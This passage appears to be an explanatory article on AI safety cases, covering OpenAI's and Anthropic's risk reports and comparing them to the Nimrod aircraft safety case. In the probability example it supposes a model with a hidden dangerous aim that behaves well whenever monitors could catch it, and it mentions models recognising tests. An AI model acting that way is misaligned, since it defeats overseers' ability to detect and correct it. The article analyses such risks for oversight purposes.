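OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a new routine in which staff review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release. They also write safety cases, which are arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for oil platforms and aircraft.

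Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its chapter on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that Claude models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret and that the company has considered the right threats. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

This format makes it easier to see how the claims depend on each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and a 20% chance that monitoring would miss it. If the two are unrelated:

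chance of an undetected dangerous aim = 10% × 20% = 2%

But if a model with such an aim is also good at noticing when somebody is watching, it might behave well whenever the monitors could catch it, and the chance would approach 10%. A reader can't question the label "CB-1" in this way.

#### What happened with the Nimrod

A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case should have revealed the design flaws behind the fire. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paper exercise. BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and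 another 30% unclassified.

They were confident of the answer before they began, and they were not overloaded, since they had one safety case for one type of aircraft. AI companies could fall into the same habit, because each release without a disaster makes the next look safer. Anthropic's case for Opus 5 already relied partly on its having "no new concerning alignment properties relative to prior models". An aircraft's 30-year record at least applies to the same type of aircraft, while a Claude flagship usually has a successor within months. However, a company that assumed its models were safe would be unlikely to have raised its risk estimate in August or shelved a finished model in September.

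Outside review might help prevent complacency. But Anthropic's policy requires it only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's public version leaves out important information. No model has crossed that threshold, so no report has required outside review. A trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review, and Anthropic was running pilot reviews in February. For ordinary reports, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is good enough.

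The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence firm QinetiQ, which approved the work without checking it properly. Such a failure would be harder to hide under Anthropic's rules, which call for an outside reviewer to publish comments on the report's reasoning, any disagreements and what the company left out. Other people could then judge whether the reviewer had read the report.
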